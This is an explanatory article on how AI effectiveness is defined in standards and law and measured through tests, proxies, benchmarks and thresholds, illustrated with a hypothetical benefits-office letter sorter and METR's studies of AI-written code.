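# Defining and measuring the effectiveness of AI systems in real-world use

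## What it means for an AI system to be effective

An AI system is effective to the degree that it achieves the goals people set for it, with its actual users and under actual working conditions. Effectiveness therefore depends on the particular use. The same program can work well in one office and badly in another that has different mail, staff and scanners. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates AI has to judge its effectiveness, usually in advance and from tests that only partly resemble the real use.

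### Models, systems and tests

Most AI is built around a model, a program that turns an input (a photograph, a question, a scanned page) into an output (a label, an answer, a decision). In ordinary software, a programmer writes the decision logic, but a model gets its logic from patterns in data, according to the US Department of Defense's manual on testing such systems (DoD, 2024). During training, a developer collects examples, often with the right answer attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the outputs come close to the right answers.

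A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 letters a month, and each has to reach the team that can deal with it, such as housing, disability or appeals. Clerks used to open and sort the letters, but the office now wants software to do the sorting. A developer therefore takes several years of old letters, notes which team finally handled each one, and trains a model to predict the team from the text.

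The system the office then runs includes the model, a scanner that photographs each page, a program that turns the image into text, a rule that passes doubtful letters to a clerk, and somebody to clear the paper jams. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, likewise counts equipment, programs, documentation and personnel as parts of a complete system. The distinction between model and system matters in practice because even a flawless model will misdirect letters if the scanner crops the last lines of every page.

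To measure how well the model sorts letters, the developer runs a held-out test, using old letters that were kept out of training. Scores on the training letters would be misleadingly high, because the model may have learned coincidences that don't help with new letters, such as one claimant who wrote forty times or a reference number that happened to go with appeals. Good performance on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act distinguishes training data, which are used to fit the model, from validation data, which help the developer tune it, and testing data, which are used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

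The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of cases the model gets right. DoD's glossary ties that percentage to "a specific dataset". If a model sorts 97 of 100 test letters correctly, the 97% describes its performance on those letters. It is evidence about next month's post only to the extent that the test letters resemble the deployment population, meaning all the cases the system will handle in real use, in their real proportions.

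A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The benefits office could give a language model a description of each team and ask it where a letter belongs, without training it on old letters. An agent is a system in which a model, now usually a language model, takes a series of steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a database. In the benefits office, an agent might open the claimant's file, find that the letter answers a request from the appeals team, forward it and enter a deadline. Effectiveness means the same thing for these systems, but agents are harder to score because the tester has to check the result of a chain of actions, and several different chains may lead to a good result.

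### Definitions in standards and law

The most useful definition comes from ISO's ergonomics standard 9241-11, which defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". A system can be accurate but incomplete, for example if it sorts half of an office's incoming letters without a mistake and leaves the other half unsorted. The definition also concerns what users achieve with the system's help. ISO counts as users the people who operate a system, rely on its output or maintain it, so the users of a letter-sorting system include the teams that receive the letters as well as the clerk who scans them.

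A goal, for ISO, is an intended outcome, and a task is a set of activities that someone undertakes to reach it. Reading and labelling letters is a task. The goal is that each letter reaches the right team, and it would remain the goal if the office went back to sorting by hand. (Whether a given measure really captures the goal is a problem of its own.)

Effectiveness also depends on the context of use: the users, goals, tasks, resources and environment. ISO includes the social, cultural and organisational environment as well as the technical and physical one. It treats usability, which includes effectiveness, as an outcome of use and explicitly not as an attribute of a product. A vendor's claim that a sorter "is 98% effective" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies for whom, for what and where.

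The standard's other two components of usability are efficiency and satisfaction. Efficiency relates the results to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is the extent to which people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Expectations are therefore separate from effectiveness, and measuring them takes separate studies. The separation is useful because people's reactions may not match how well a system works. Clerks may resent a system that sorts letters better than they did if they expected perfection, or be delighted with a poor one if they never hear about the letters it misdirected.

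Software engineers have included the same core idea in a broader model. Together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO maintains a family of quality models that separate product quality, the properties of the software itself, from quality in use, the effects of using it. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), number 25019, covers quality in use for all kinds of software. According to *ISO/IEC 25019*, a page on arc42's reference site for software quality, the model consists of beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Beneficialness includes usability, which in turn includes effectiveness. Acceptability includes trustworthiness, defined as users' confidence, on grounds they can verify, that the system meets their expectations. ISO/IEC also require evaluators to specify the context of use first, and to specify it again when it changes. If an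 office starts feeding emails into its letter sorter, for example, the context has changed and the old figures no longer describe what the sorter does.

ISO/IEC 25059, *Software engineering* (2023), deals specifically with AI. Its closest concept to effectiveness is functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision its users need. ISO/IEC acknowledge that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances and that some rate of error is normal, so correctness is a matter of degree and has to be measured. They add robustness, the degree to which a system stays correct under any circumstances, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid inputs. Both are properties of the product, and they contribute to effectiveness without guaranteeing it. For example, a system can label a letter correctly, but the letter can then wait three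 weeks because the team that receives it has no staff.

A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation. The draft, available in its European version as CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), aligns the model with newer parent standards and adds environmental sustainability and a model for AI services. It does not change the definitions of functional correctness and robustness. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. ISO's project page still lists the work at that stage, while arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* already refers to a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date. Until the new edition appears, the 2023 text is the one to cite.

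*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "valid and reliable" as its closest heading to effectiveness and treats both qualities as necessary for trustworthiness. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Unlike ISO's wording, this definition includes time. NIST also calls for every accuracy figure to be accompanied by a test set that represents the conditions of expected use, and it warns that accuracy can be in tension with robustness, the ability to hold up across varied circumstances. The framework is under revision.

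The EU AI Act defines the performance of an AI system as its "ability [...] to achieve its intended purpose". Whether a system performs well therefore depends largely on how that purpose is stated, and this is up to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The intended purpose covers the specific context and conditions of use that the provider gives in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The conditions in which the provider intends the system to work make up its operating domain. A provider could define that domain so narrowly (typed letters, one language, clean scans) that almost any system would succeed in it. Including sales material makes this harder, because a provider that advertises a system as able to sort all incoming post makes all incoming post part of its purpose.

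American law on medical devices, including those that contain AI, sets a more demanding test. FDA (2012), the US Food and Drug Administration, accepts a device as effective when valid scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that it will produce "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population, when used as intended and with adequate directions and warnings. The result has to be large enough to matter to a patient, and enough patients have to get it, though the rule sets no number for either. The evidence must come principally from well-controlled investigations, which compare the device with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or the known course of the disease. ISO's definition doesn't include such a comparison, and the benefits office would do well to add one. A sorter that sends 96% of letters to the right team is an improvement only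 if the clerks sent a smaller share correctly, or the same share at greater cost. The rule dates from 1978, and eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, still listed it in July 2026.

Armed forces have an equivalent term, operational effectiveness. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), defines it as a system's overall ability to support the success of a mission when representative operators use it in the intended environment. DOT&E's *Reporting of OTE Results* (2010) gives a longer definition that includes organisation, tactics, supportability and threat. Both documents put the mission above the specification, so a radio that meets every contract requirement would still fail if soldiers could not use it in the rain. For AI, a DoD manual requires testers to evaluate the model within the whole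 system, including the human-machine team, and to use independent test data that the developers never see. The manual applies mainly to models that learned from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature.

All these definitions tie success to a purpose and to conditions of use. Functional correctness and the EU's "ability" are properties of the system, whereas ISO's effectiveness, the device rule and operational effectiveness concern what happens once people use it. If the clerks distrust the sorter and overrule half its correct labels, it becomes much less effective in ISO's sense, even though its functional correctness hasn't changed. ISO's definition is more useful because the goals belong to the people using the system. Under that definition, functional correctness is one of the causes of effectiveness.

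### Efficacy and effectiveness

AI evaluation often blurs a distinction that medicine has long made between efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary practice. A drug may reliably lower blood pressure in a trial where nurses watch patients swallow it, but do much less for people who often forget to take it.

The two call for different studies. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. *Pragmatic randomized controlled trials* contrasts the classical, tightly controlled version with a pragmatic version that mirrors everyday clinical practice. The classical trial is designed for internal validity, meaning confidence that the treatment, and nothing else, caused the difference. The pragmatic trial is designed for external validity, meaning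 confidence that the result carries over to ordinary patients and clinics. Decision-makers need both kinds. If the benefits office knew only that many letters still went astray after it installed the sorter, it could not tell whether the cause was the model, the scanner or clerks ignoring the labels. A controlled test of the model would help to identify the cause, but it would not show how well the office copes on a Monday after a public holiday.

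The distinction is useful for AI because most published results for AI systems resemble measures of efficacy. A developer assembles a clean dataset, removes unreadable items, fixes the question and counts right answers. In ordinary use, some letters are stained with coffee and others concern two teams at once. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes the same point about military AI, warning that technical measures of a module or a system may not track its operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

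The parallel with drugs is imperfect, mostly in ways that make effectiveness harder to establish for AI. A held-out test of a model usually involves no users, whereas even the most controlled drug trial involves patients. The test is therefore further from practice than an efficacy trial and closer to a laboratory assay. A proper efficacy study of the letter sorter would give it to some clerks and withhold it from others. A drug also stays the same compound after approval, while a developer may replace the model inside an AI system every few months, so evidence of effectiveness quickly becomes dated. The legal term "effectiveness" can also mislead, because FDA relies principally on well-controlled investigations to prove it, and a clinical researcher would call much of that evidence efficacy. FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, which sets no policy, has since invited proposals for measuring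 AI-enabled devices in real-world use, and FDA says it is concerned with whether such devices remain safe and effective after deployment.

### The quantity to estimate

Suppose the cases a system meets fall into separate situations, each with its own frequency and its own rate of success. Effectiveness, as a number, is then

E = Σₛ p(s) × g(s)

Here p(s) is the share of cases in real use in which situation s occurs, and g(s) is the chance of achieving the goal in that situation. The symbol Σₛ means the sum of the products over all situations. Because the shares add up to 1, E is an average of the success rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If a goal can be partly achieved, g(s) can be the average degree of achievement instead of a chance.

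In the benefits office, 90% of letters are typed, 9% are handwritten and 1% are urgent. An urgent letter, such as one from someone about to lose their home, counts only as urgent, whether typed or handwritten, so each letter belongs to exactly one row.

| Situation | Share, p | Letters a month | Success, g | Letters that reach the right team | p × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90% | 9,000 | 98% | 8,820 | 88.2% |
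| Handwritten | 9% | 900 | 80% | 720 | 7.2% |
| Urgent | 1% | 100 | 90% | 90 | 0.9% |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | | 9,630 | 96.3% |

E is 96.3%, and 370 letters a month go astray. Of these, 180 are typed and 180 are handwritten, although there are ten times as many typed letters in the post. Handwritten letters therefore go astray at ten times the rate of typed ones, which E does not show. The office would want to know this first if it had money for only one improvement.

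Dividing the cases more finely does not change E, but it shows where the system does better or worse. If we split the 900 handwritten letters into 600 in a clear hand, with 90% success, and 300 in a poor one, with 60%, the total is still 720 successes. But someone has to choose the situations, and results for one that nobody thought of stay hidden in the average of a larger one.

E also counts every failure equally, though a misdirected change of address may only delay someone by a day, while a misdirected plea about an eviction may mean they lose their home. NIST asks evaluators to consider that some types of failure cause greater harm. Evaluators can weight failures by harm, and someone must also decide how high E has to be, because the formula doesn't set the weights or the threshold.

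### How things go wrong in p and in g

No one observes E before a system is in use. What a developer has is a test, with its own mix of cases, q(s), and its own success rates, h(s). The test score is T = Σₛ q(s) × h(s), and its distance from the truth splits neatly:

T − E = Σₛ [q(s) − p(s)] × h(s) + Σₛ p(s) × [h(s) − g(s)]

The sum that contains q(s) − p(s) is the error from testing on the wrong mix. The sum that contains h(s) − g(s) is the error from success rates that do not hold in use. If the developer tests the sorter on typed letters only, the score is 98%, which is 1.7 points too high, entirely because of the mix. If the test has equal numbers of typed, handwritten and urgent letters, the score is 89.3%, which is 7 points too low for the same reason. If the mix is right but the test letters come from a better scanner that raises the success rate on handwriting to 90%, the score is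 97.2%, which is 0.9 points too high because the sorter will not reach that rate in the office.

The quantity g accounts for unseen data. The office cares about letters that have not arrived yet, and success on training letters is weak evidence of success on new ones. A held-out test estimates g for new letters of the same kinds and from the same source.

A new setting can change both p and g. If the sorter moves to a rural office where 30% of letters are handwritten, 69% typed and 1% urgent, E falls to 92.5% even though every success rate stays the same. If people there also write in a dialect absent from the model's training data, g falls as well. A difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift. Shift that develops over time after the system has gone into use is called drift. For example, parliament creates a new benefit, and letters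 about it start to arrive that fit no team label in the old data. With drift, p, g and therefore E all depend on the date.

Edge cases are rare, extreme or unanticipated situations in which a system is more likely to fail. Each has a small p and often a low g, so any one of them barely affects E. If the system failed on every urgent letter, E would drop by 0.9 points, to 95.4%, and a manager who watched only the total might attribute the drop to chance. But rare situations add up. If fifty kinds of unusual letter each make up one in a thousand, together they are 5% of the post, and a system that fails on half of them loses 2.5 points, about two thirds of all the failures in the table.

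Consistency means succeeding every time on the same task and on close variants of it, and a success rate alone does not show it. An 80% success rate on handwritten letters could mean that the system always sorts the same 80% of letters correctly and always fails on the rest, or that it has an 80% chance of sorting each letter correctly on each try. E is the same in both cases for a single pass through the post. But if the system scans every letter three times, it sorts 80% of them correctly all three times in the first case and about 51% in the second.

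The chance that the goal is achieved, g, also depends on users, because the model's output is only one step toward the goal. Suppose a model labels letters correctly with probability m, and a clerk who checks the labels corrects a share c of the wrong ones and makes a share o of the right ones wrong. Then g = m × (1 − o) + (1 − m) × c. If the model is right 80% of the time and the clerk corrects half its errors but spoils 2% of its correct labels, g is 88.4%. If the clerk accepts every label, g stays at 80%. When the system abstains and hands a letter to a person, success depends on what that person does with it.

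Generalisation and edge cases are central because any test covers a finite number of past cases, while E concerns future ones. Every estimate of g therefore assumes that success on tested cases carries over to untested ones. That assumption is safest for typed letters, of which there are thousands, and weakest for kinds of letter with few examples. A random sample of 1,000 letters from the office's post would contain about ten urgent ones. The system would fail on exactly one of those ten about 9% of the time if its true success rate were 99%, and about 12% of the time if it were 70%, so that result would hardly help to tell an excellent system from a bad one. To find out, the office would have to collect many more urgent letters than its ordinary post supplies. It would also have to think of kinds of letter that have never arrived before it could test them.

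## From an intended goal to a measure

The figures for the letter sorter depend on someone being able to tell whether a letter has reached the right team. The benefits office has to decide what counts as success before it can measure anything. It starts from a purpose, states the outcome it wants, picks an observable event, turns that event into a measure, and sets the threshold a system must reach before the office accepts it.

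| Step | In the benefits office | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Claimants get the right decision in time | The purpose is too vague to check |
| Intended outcome | Each letter reaches the team that can deal with it | People want different outcomes |
| Observable event | The first team to receive a letter keeps it | The event happens without the outcome, or the outcome without the event |
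| Measure | The share of a month's letters that the first team keeps | The count leaves out some letters |
| Threshold | At least 95% | Nobody can say why it is 95% |

A mistake early in the chain carries through to the end, however carefully the office counts. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, distinguishes two checks that catch different mistakes: verification, which compares a system with its specification, and validation, which compares it with the needs of a particular use. If the contract requires correct labels on 95% of letters, the developer can verify the sorter without visiting the office, but validating it requires knowing that a letter about an eviction is worthless to the housing team if it arrives a week late. NIST notes that the end user usually has this knowledge but lacks the developer's insight into the model,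 so neither can build the whole chain alone.

### Vague goals and conflicting interests

"Better service for claimants" is a reasonable purpose, but one evaluator could test it by timing decisions and another by surveying claimants. NIST warns that evaluators will struggle to turn the objectives of high-level tasks into measurements, and that some objectives will never yield testable criteria. It therefore treats testing, which follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure, as only one method of evaluation. If the office wants letters handled "with care", it may learn more from interviewing twenty claimants than from inventing a care score, though interviews are less precise and depend more on the interviewer's judgement.

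It often helps to say what would not count as success. The office might decide to count a letter as a failure if it reaches the right team after the claimant's deadline. This would rule out a sorter that leaves difficult letters in a queue for a fortnight.

Only some people may share a goal, even if it is precise. Suppose the office can choose between its present sorter and a rival that gets 97% of typed letters and 80% of handwritten ones right. The rival's overall effectiveness is 95.5%, against 96.3% for the present sorter. The rival misdirects 80 more letters each month but no urgent ones, whereas the present sorter misdirects ten urgent letters. A manager who pays for staff time to retrieve lost letters would keep the present sorter, and a claimant about to lose a home would want the rival. More testing won't settle the disagreement, because both sides already accept the numbers. Someone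 with authority has to decide how much each side's losses count, preferably before the office buys either system.

### When a proxy comes apart from the goal

Nobody at the office can check where each of 10,000 letters should have gone, so the office counts how many stay with the first team that receives them. This count is a proxy measure, something easier to measure that stands in for the goal. It works as long as teams keep the letters that belong to them and forward the rest.

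Suppose the teams are overworked and forward only 200 of the 370 letters that go astray each month, leaving the other 170 in a tray. The proxy then shows 98% success while the true figure is still 96.3%, and the proxy would rise further if the teams stopped forwarding altogether. If the manager then rewards teams for forwarding few letters, they will leave more in the tray. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

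The sorter's training data contains a second proxy. The developer labelled each old letter with the team that finally handled it, which was not always the team that should have. If housing officers spent years answering appeals that nobody passed on, sending appeals to housing counts as correct on the held-out test. A score of 97% on that test then measures how often the model agrees with past practice, including past mistakes.

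Public data on self-driving cars show the same problem on a larger scale. Under California's older reporting rules, companies testing these cars had to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues argue that people misread these reports as a safety ranking. A company could lower its count by choosing quieter roads, and the reports left out tests on private roads and some testing outside the state. Even accurate counts may therefore be of little use for judging which car is safer.

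### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before AI developers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call such a quality a construct, and they ask whether each test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The same question applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark presented as a test of "reasoning" might consist of school mathematics problems.

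Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct, so a sorting test without handwritten letters lacks it. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, and ecological validity if its tasks resemble real settings. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different constructs. If several sorters rank in the same order on the office's sorting test as on a test of reading blurred print, the sorting test may mostly measure how well they read blurred print.

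*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive systematic review of how benchmark developers deal with these issues. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the developers wanted to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the developers' claims based on the results.

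Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 28.5% relied entirely on tasks their developers had constructed, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others could not easily tell a real difference from luck. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to appeared in 53.4% of the papers, including the 31.2% that compared it with a more realistic setting.

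Bean and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions can unintentionally distort a result. Some benchmarks reuse questions from mathematics exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. In the terms of the previous section, the test has the wrong mix of situations, q(s), even though every question comes from a real exam.

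Their eight recommendations follow the steps of building a benchmark. Developers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample tasks representatively, state the limits of reused data, guard against contamination (models having seen the test in training), compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Keeping other skills from affecting the score is difficult. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structured format, so a model that knows the answer may lose the point by getting the format wrong.

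The review's percentages are better read as rough proportions. Most papers were assessed by one reviewer, and when two reviewers assessed the same 46, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Still, the shortages of realistic tasks and statistical tests are so large that they would remain even if reviewers disagreed considerably.

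*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models by their scores on each of 56 benchmarks and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other. For many safety concepts, agreement between benchmarks for the same concept was weak. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings agreed about as closely across different concepts as within the same one. Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, sometimes agreed better than benchmarks on the same subject.

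Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model, so a buyer may mistake evidence that the model reasons well for evidence that it is fair.

Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, because two developers may have defined the same word differently and each measured what they meant by it properly. The finding about abilities may partly reflect model size. The openly available models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, so rankings could agree closely even if reasoning and knowledge were quite separate abilities. Either way, a buyer should look at a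 benchmark's tasks before relying on its name. Evaluators have no standard way to do this yet, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software development allows an unusually direct comparison between a proxy and the goal. Many benchmarks count a task as solved when the AI's code passes automatic tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. In an open-source project, however, a contributor submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. The maintainer also cares whether others will be able to read and maintain the code.

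The evaluation group METR has twice compared test results with human review of AI-written code. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent could not see, in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes.

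Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. So the agent's work was useful, but much less so than "solved" implies. METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, made these rough estimates. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a fairly basic agent.

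For the follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the issues, without being told whether a person or a machine had written them. Apart from a small check, they saw only code that had passed the benchmark's automatic grader. METR counted code that had failed the grader as rejected.

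METR also mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the AI code that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected some patches over style and project standards, and others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

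Maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the AI models, since missing tests had made every passing submission in the earlier study unacceptable. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after the maintainer's comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The study covers only part of one benchmark, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. METR found weaker evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than the automatic score, but this difference in growth largely disappeared when it kept only the models that had been the best of their time.

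Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so a different solution may fail them even if it works equally well. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at code that had failed the grader, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. Shortly before METR published these results, however, OpenAI had stopped recommending the benchmark because some of its tests reject correct solutions and because it was increasingly contaminated (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

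In the formula for a test's error, a proxy like this widens the gap between h(s), the success rate in the test, and g(s), the success rate in use, even when the test has exactly the right mix of realistic tasks. The remedy, which METR used, is to ask the people who will rely on the work to judge a sample of the cases that the proxy counts as successes and some that it counts as failures. The benefits office could do this in an afternoon by having someone from each team check 200 letters that nobody forwarded.

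### Building an evaluation from the organisation's goals

Most of these problems arise when an evaluator starts with an available test and asks afterwards what it shows. NIST's latest proposal, the *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), is a draft method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives instead. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

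The method produces a custom assessment in which evaluators test a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts they want to measure. The consultant Larry Marks describes the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026). An organisation first states and organises its objectives. It then defines what to measure and builds the assessment, applies it and takes the measurements, and finally combines and questions the results. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, it also cites Goodhart's law as a reason not to rely on benchmarks alone, and recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real settings.

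In the first stage, the benefits office would write down that claimants need decisions in time, before anyone discusses accuracy. A held-out test could then provide evidence about labels, and a two-week trial in the post room could do the same for delays. Because this approach is flexible, two offices may design assessments too different for their results to be compared. The objective will also stay vague if the people in the first stage don't make it specific.

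To make that early work more uniform, Choong, Greene and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) propose a worksheet in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. It has six headings: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts, and the metrics. Users include indirect ones, such as loan applicants whose files a bank employee processes with AI, and impacts include harmful ones. The benefits office would have to list claimants as well as clerks among its users, and missed evictions as well as saved hours among its impacts.

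The researchers tried the worksheet with 17 experts from the American financial sector, who supplied six use cases, such as drafting credit memos and filing reports of suspicious transactions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 test scenarios in three steps, with people checking its work after each of the first two. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally wrote a short story of someone using the system, with an objective for the evaluator. Two researchers reviewed all the scenarios by hand. Because the titles were checked first, reviewers didn't have to read detailed stories about things that no bank does.

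The scenarios were meant for red-teaming, in which evaluators deliberately try to make a system fail, and they suit that purpose better than estimating effectiveness. Each use case received about the same number of scenarios, regardless of how often it comes up in a bank. An average over all 107 would therefore be a poor estimate of E without the frequencies, p(s). Choong and colleagues add that they have not yet formally tested their scenario-quality checklist with outside experts, and that their experts came mostly from large institutions. They also note that a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may never learn whether the report helped the police, a problem that no worksheet can solve. The benefits office may likewise never learn whether a correctly sorted letter saved someone's home.

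### Setting the threshold

To decide whether to use the sorter, the office needs a threshold as well as a measure. Four kinds of threshold are common: an absolute level, a comparison with present practice, a floor for each subgroup, and a cap on serious errors. The office can apply three of them to the figures it already has.

| Kind of threshold | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
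| Absolute level | At least 95% of all letters reach the right team | 96.3% | Pass |
| Floor for each subgroup | At least 90% of each type do | Typed 98%, handwritten 80%, urgent 90% | Fail |
| Cap on costly errors | At most 1 urgent letter in 1,000 goes astray | 1 in 10 | Fail |

The absolute level is the easiest to state, but it is also the easiest to satisfy for the wrong reasons. The sorter would still pass, with an overall score of 95.4%, even if it misdirected every urgent letter. A single overall level also gives the developer little reason to work on the hard cases. Raising success on typed letters from 98% to 99% adds 0.9 points to the total, as much as raising it on handwritten letters from 80% to 90%. Getting every urgent letter right would add only 0.1 points.

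A floor for each subgroup prevents that, and here the handwritten letters fall ten points short of it. But the result depends on how the groups are drawn. If handwritten letters were split by legibility, those in a clear hand, with 90% success, would just pass, and those in a poor hand, with 60%, would fail badly. If the groups are very small, some will fall below the floor by chance alone.

The cap is stricter because the office has decided that misdirecting an urgent letter is much worse than any other error. The sorter's rate is a hundred times the cap. With 100 urgent letters a month, a system that just met the cap would misdirect about one urgent letter every ten months. The office also needs the other thresholds, because a developer could meet the cap by marking every second letter as urgent, which would overwhelm the staff who handle urgent cases.

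It often makes the most sense to compare an AI system with present practice, because the office has to sort its post with or without the system. The office should measure how well its clerks sort letters rather than assume that they are perfect. In METR's study, for example, maintainers accepted fewer than 90% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so the human developers would have failed a 90% acceptance requirement.

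The comparison has to be fair, though. According to Lin and colleagues, a comparison can be unfair because the event counted doesn't reflect the ability in question, or because the two sides had different opportunities to fail, worked in different conditions, or had their failures recorded differently. Crash reports to the American road safety regulator, for example, don't include the miles driven, so a large fleet looks dangerous just because it is large. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver did better, comparing their crash rates with benchmarks for human drivers. But such a study still depends on matching roads and conditions, and on mileage data from a company with an interest in the result. In the benefits office, the sorter logs every letter, while the clerks' mistakes are discovered only when someone complains, which would make the clerks look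 better than they are. A fairer test would give both the same letters and have a third person check the results.

A threshold like 95% needs a justification, since the sorter would have failed at 97%, which sounds no less reasonable. One way to justify a threshold is to calculate how many errors the sorter can make before it takes more staff time than it saves. Suppose a clerk needs half a minute to sort a letter and staff need ten minutes to recover a misdirected one. The sorter then takes no more staff time than the clerks as long as it misdirects at most five more letters per hundred than they do, because five recoveries take 50 minutes, the same as sorting a hundred letters by hand. This calculation leaves out the price of the software and the claimants' lost time. If the office includes the claimants' time, the permitted number of extra errors falls, and for urgent letters it may well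 be zero.

Where no such calculation is possible, an evaluator can at least check whether the conclusion depends on the exact number. METR replaced the maintainers' yes-or-no decision with a lower bar, under which a patch passed if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches passed. The AI models' scores were still roughly half of what the automatic grader gave them, so the finding did not depend on the maintainers' last few objections. The office's overall verdict is more sensitive, since it changes if the threshold moves from 96% to 97%, while its verdict on urgent letters would be the same under any cap stricter than one in ten. The office should also write its thresholds down before it sees the results, because once it knows that the sorter scored 96.3%, it can easily find reasons to set the threshold at 95%.

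## Performance on unseen data from the same source

Before the benefits office buys its sorter, it wants to predict next month's results from letters it already has. A held-out test allows this, assuming the test letters and the future letters are independent draws from the same source.

### The sampling assumption

Imagine an endless pile of all the kinds of letter the office receives, in their real proportions. A model's expected error is the share of that pile it would sort wrongly. Since nobody can observe it in advance, the developer measures the test error, which is the share the model gets wrong in a sample of n letters:

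expected error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

test error = (number of sampled letters with f(x) ≠ y) / n

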